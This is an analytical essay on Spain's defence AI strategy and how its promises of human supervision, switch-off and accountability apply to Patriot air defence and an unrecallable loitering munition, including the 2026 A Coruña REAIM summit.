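In the 2023 strategy, Spain's Ministry of Defence promised that people would be able to supervise its AI systems and switch them off. Millán says the strategy also explicitly rules out autonomous weapons, but a lawyer who cites the published text describes something closer to "not for now". On either account, Spain can probably keep supervised air defences that the US military would class as autonomous.

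### What the ministry promised

The strategy's principles include supervision and a means of switching systems off. Pérez García, who cites the text in the ministry's official bulletin of 6 July 2023, reports a further condition that AI may be used only if there is a "clear and unequivocal possibility" of identifying the person responsible for the system. These conditions don't specify who decides to fire, so a weapon could choose its own targets and still comply, as long as somebody could supervise it, switch it off and be held responsible for it.

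Spain says more about human control in its 2025 statement to the UN, but the wording varies. In one passage it says that it does not delegate responsibility to machines, which would still let a machine pick every target as long as an officer was held responsible. In another it rules out delegating "the final decision". On the last page it promises only that critical decisions will not be left "exclusively" to AI, which would let a machine decide while a person watched. Spain also wrote that it was still working to ensure effective human control over critical decisions in operations. The promise about the final decision is the strongest of these, but the variation suggests that the drafters had not settled on one rule.

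To support human control, Spain also promised that operators will understand a system's limits and be able to intervene when it doesn't work as intended, and that their actions will be traceable. The ministry will test each system outside the environment it was trained in. For a weapon, this could be the hardest promise to keep. Engineers would have to find out, for example, how software trained to recognise armoured vehicles in open desert performs in a wooded valley full of tractors.

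Spain does not mention autonomous weapons anywhere in the statement, though it lists target acquisition among the military activities that AI is changing.

### Two accounts of the exclusion

After describing drone swarms in Ukraine, Millán Martínez told his audience in passing that he had deliberately left out lethal autonomous systems because the strategy "explicitly" removes them from Spain's arsenal. He did not quote the passage.

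Pérez García gives a different account in the same issue of the law journal. He lists ten initial uses of AI from the strategy, including intelligence, electronic warfare, cyber defence, logistics and autonomous behaviour in unmanned systems. He says that the ministry did not initially plan to put AI into lethal weapons, but that the list does not prevent it from adding other uses "in a more or less distant future".

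His version is broader than Millán's in the short term because it would keep AI out of all lethal weapons, even a missile whose operator picks every target. It is weaker in the long term because the ministry could later add any lethal weapon that uses AI, including autonomous ones.

The ministry probably chose not to start with lethal weapons, and Millán, who headed CESTIC at the time, described that choice as an exclusion. He and Pérez García could both be right if the strategy bans autonomous weapons in one place and lists initial uses in another. But Pérez García, a lawyer, discusses autonomous weapons at length and would surely have reported a ban if he had found one. He also follows the text closely enough to list the uses and quote a condition, while Millán was giving a speech. Neither man quotes the strategy's own sentence on lethal weapons, so readers would need issue 131 of the bulletin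 to settle the question.

Any exclusion would be hard to enforce because the initial list includes unmanned systems. A drone that flies itself, recognises vehicles and reports them falls within the strategy. If the army then armed it and had an operator confirm every shot, a software change removing that confirmation might be enough to make it an autonomous weapon. A later Secretary of State could also lift even an explicit exclusion by issuing another resolution.

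### Testing the promises on two weapons

In its automatic mode, Patriot selects and attacks incoming aircraft and missiles while a crew watches and can stop it. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something that matches its target description, such as an enemy radar, and dives onto it. Some models have a link that lets an operator call off the attack, but the one in this test does not, so nobody can recall it after launch.

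| Promise | Patriot in automatic mode | Munition that no one can recall |
|---|---|---|
| The design allows clear human supervision | Yes | Only before launch |
| People can switch it off if it misbehaves | Yes, if they notice in time | No |
| Someone can identify the person responsible | Yes, the officer in command | Yes, whoever ordered the launch |
| The machine does not take the final decision (2025 statement) | Doubtful, since the crew can only veto | No, unless the launch counts as the final decision |

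The munition fails the strategy's switch-off requirement, regardless of one's view of autonomous weapons in general. Nobody can recall an ordinary shell either, but a gunner aims it at a particular place and it lands within a minute or so. The munition may circle for hours, and in that time the enemy could move the radar into a hospital courtyard. The munition could then carry out an attack that the officer who approved the launch never considered.

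Pérez García summarises scenarios by the legal scholar Boutin, one of which fits the munition well. In it, an operator who cannot control a weapon after activating it would not be responsible for what it then does, but the state bodies that authorised its use could be. The ministry could therefore meet its condition of an identifiable person by naming a senior officer, even if the operator could not control the munition.

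Patriot passes most of the test, but the promise about the final decision is a problem. A crew that watches and does nothing has arguably decided to let the missile launch, but it may also have just been too slow to stop it.

### Which weapons count as autonomous?

Whether Spain has ruled out autonomous weapons depends on how "autonomous" is defined. Patriot in automatic mode is autonomous under the 2012 US directive, but Moliner called it semi-autonomous.

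*Marco de derecho internacional público y usos militares de la inteligencia artificial* (Lamas López and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2023) uses the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which is a weapon that operates without meaningful human control over the selection and attack of individual targets. Spain has backed a narrower test in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2022 it joined six other European states, including France and Germany, in a working paper that proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons.

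| Definition | Patriot in automatic mode | Munition that no one can recall |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Moliner's classes, 2019 | Semi-autonomous | Out of the loop |
| European expert group | Not autonomous if the crew has real control | Autonomous |
| Spain and six other states, 2022 | Outside the proposed ban | Arguably outside it too, because a commander orders the launch |

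The ministry can hardly have meant the American definition, because that would have excluded weapons Spain already had in service. The army has Patriot batteries, and the navy's F-100 frigates carry Aegis, which Moliner put in the same class. The strategy may not apply to these systems at all, since their automatic modes are decades old and do not depend on machine learning.

Under the narrowest definition, by contrast, a promise to forgo autonomous weapons would give up very little, because few armies want a weapon under no human command. To have any practical effect, Millán's exclusion must cover weapons like the munition, which people launch deliberately and then cannot control. Neither he nor Pérez García says whether it does.

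European funding rules may restrict Spanish industry more firmly than the strategy does. Lamas López and Peralta Gutiérrez, a navy engineer and a judge, report that the European Defence Fund cannot finance lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over targeting and attack. A Spanish company must accept that condition to get a grant from the fund, regardless of the ministry's resolution, but it could still develop such a weapon with other money.

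### When the crew has only seconds

A stop button is useful only if the operator has the time and knowledge to use it. If twenty missiles approach a Patriot battery and the crew has one minute to respond, it has three seconds for each. That is hardly enough time to check a target against a second source, so the operator will mostly be looking at the system's own assessment.

Three writers accept much of this in a 2026 article in the ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa. One of them is Federico Aznar Fernández-Montesinos, a navy commander and senior researcher at the IEEE. They argue that people cannot react fast enough to a drone swarm attack, so commanders must either hand lethal decisions to the machine or accept being more vulnerable to keep a person in the loop. They propose exercising most human judgement beforehand, in the rules of engagement, and treating live supervision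 as an emergency override.

People can defer too much to the machine even when they have more time. The three writers warn of "blind trust in the screen" and of commanders who become complacent. ACAMI's *Etica del uso de la IA en operaciones en el dominio cognitivo* (2026), a paper from Spain's military sciences academy, calls users' excessive confidence in AI output very serious. High accuracy makes this worse. A system that identifies targets correctly 99% of the time would make ten mistakes in a thousand identifications. The operator would have to spot them after watching hundreds of correct ones, when agreeing with the machine has nearly always looked like good judgement.

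During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Defenders of supervised systems have a good reply, at least for air defence, where hesitation also kills people when a missile is heading for a barracks or a city. The crew can exercise control before the attack by closing an area to friendly aircraft or by limiting the system to objects that fly like missiles. A person can also stop the system from firing again after a mistaken first shot. Lamas López and Peralta Gutiérrez include defence against drone swarms among the tasks in which robots and AI could protect soldiers.

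This view also has some legal support. Pérez García cites the jurist Gil, who holds that the quality of human control matters more than when a person intervenes. A crew that prepared well may have more control than one that must approve every launch in three seconds. But Gil also wants a moral agent, meaning a person, to make decisions that affect people's lives. Shooting down a missile, which has nobody aboard, comes close to meeting that requirement, but shooting down a crewed aircraft does not.

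The reply works much less well for the munition. A defending battery protects a known place against objects already approaching it, while the munition searches for a target, possibly among civilians, and no one can correct its first mistake. Lamas López and Peralta Gutiérrez report that the European Parliament demanded that a person always have the means to correct, stop or deactivate a weapon that uses AI. Patriot can meet that demand, though sometimes only formally.

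If much of the control happens in advance, Spain's promises on testing and training matter more for a fast weapon than its promise of supervision. An operator who has seen the system fail in exercises has some reason to doubt it in combat.

### Spain's position abroad and the A Coruña summit

States remain divided over limits on autonomous weapons. According to Rodríguez, some want restrictions, while others openly defend the most advanced capabilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross opposes weapons that would replace human life-and-death decisions with sensors and software. Spain's position is roughly in the middle. The 2022 working paper would ban the extreme case and regulate the others. Spain has also joined the US-led declaration on military AI, as have the other members of NATO and the EU.

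If Millán is right, Spain accepted a stricter rule for its own forces than it had proposed for all countries. In Pérez García's account, the two positions differ mostly in timing, and Spain is keeping AI out of lethal weapons for now while it waits to see what rules other countries accept.

Spain then hosted the third summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. More than 1,000 people from about 85 delegations attended, according to Revista Española de Defensa. The final declaration, "Pathways to Action", calls for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, risk assessments before deployment and clear chains of command. It also says that AI systems that advise on decisions should support human judgement and not replace it.

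As the magazine describes it, the declaration would not rule out either weapon. An army could still launch the munition after reviewing its legality, assessing its risks and naming the officer in charge. The passage on human judgement concerns systems that give advice, so it does not clearly apply to a system that attacks.

The magazine does not list the countries that signed. Spain very probably signed, since its defence and foreign ministries organised the summit and it had told the UN in 2025 that it adopted the principles in the documents from the two previous summits. Its signature would add little to what the defence ministry had already promised. Alberto Ucelay of the foreign ministry, who led the closing ceremony, wanted the conclusions to contribute to the UN's debates.

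Admiral General López Calderón used stronger language than the declaration, calling the "human in the loop" a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement" for Spain's armed forces. The term usually means that a person must choose each target, which would rule out Patriot's automatic mode. But he had just explained it as people remaining ultimately accountable for what an AI system does, which is a looser requirement. The article that recommends human supervision as an emergency override appeared a few pages later in the same issue of the magazine. Senior Spanish officers and analysts evidently use the same terms for different degrees of control.

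### What has the ministry put into practice?

In April 2025, the ministry had not finished its rules for military AI, its good-practice guide or the certification of its systems. The A Coruña summit in February 2026 would have been an obvious occasion to present any of them, but the magazine's report mentions none. They were probably still unfinished then, two and a half years after the strategy.

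The Defence Staff (EMAD) has an Artificial Intelligence Reference Centre, CRIA, within the Joint Cyber Command. Its representatives at the summit insisted that AI must always remain under human control, according to EMAD's news item *The Defence Staff's Artificial Intelligence Reference Centre has participated* (2026). They also wanted allies to share standards for evaluating AI, and favoured in-house infrastructure to protect classified information. The item does not describe the centre as having any power to approve or reject a weapon.

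The AI that Spanish forces are known to use is mostly for tasks far removed from firing weapons. The army has SILPRE, a system from the Spanish company Indra that predicts equipment failures, and a logistics officer decides what to do about them. The ministry has also looked at more sensitive uses. Pérez García notes that in October 2024 the official gazette published the award of a contract to study automating the decision process with AI. At the summit, generals from the army and the air force and a rear admiral agreed that AI should support decisions but that nobody should treat its recommendations as binding orders.

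In cyber defence, the need for speed already makes human control harder to maintain. The Joint Cyberspace Command uses AI to detect intrusions that people would miss, and CRIA's representatives said AI also helps it respond to attacks immediately. According to Aznar and his co-authors, a person still decides whether to launch a counterattack. That division is sensible, because blocking an intruder is usually easy to reverse and a counterattack could escalate a conflict. The ministry has not published comparable guidance for Patriot crews or buyers of loitering munitions on what those weapons may do alone.
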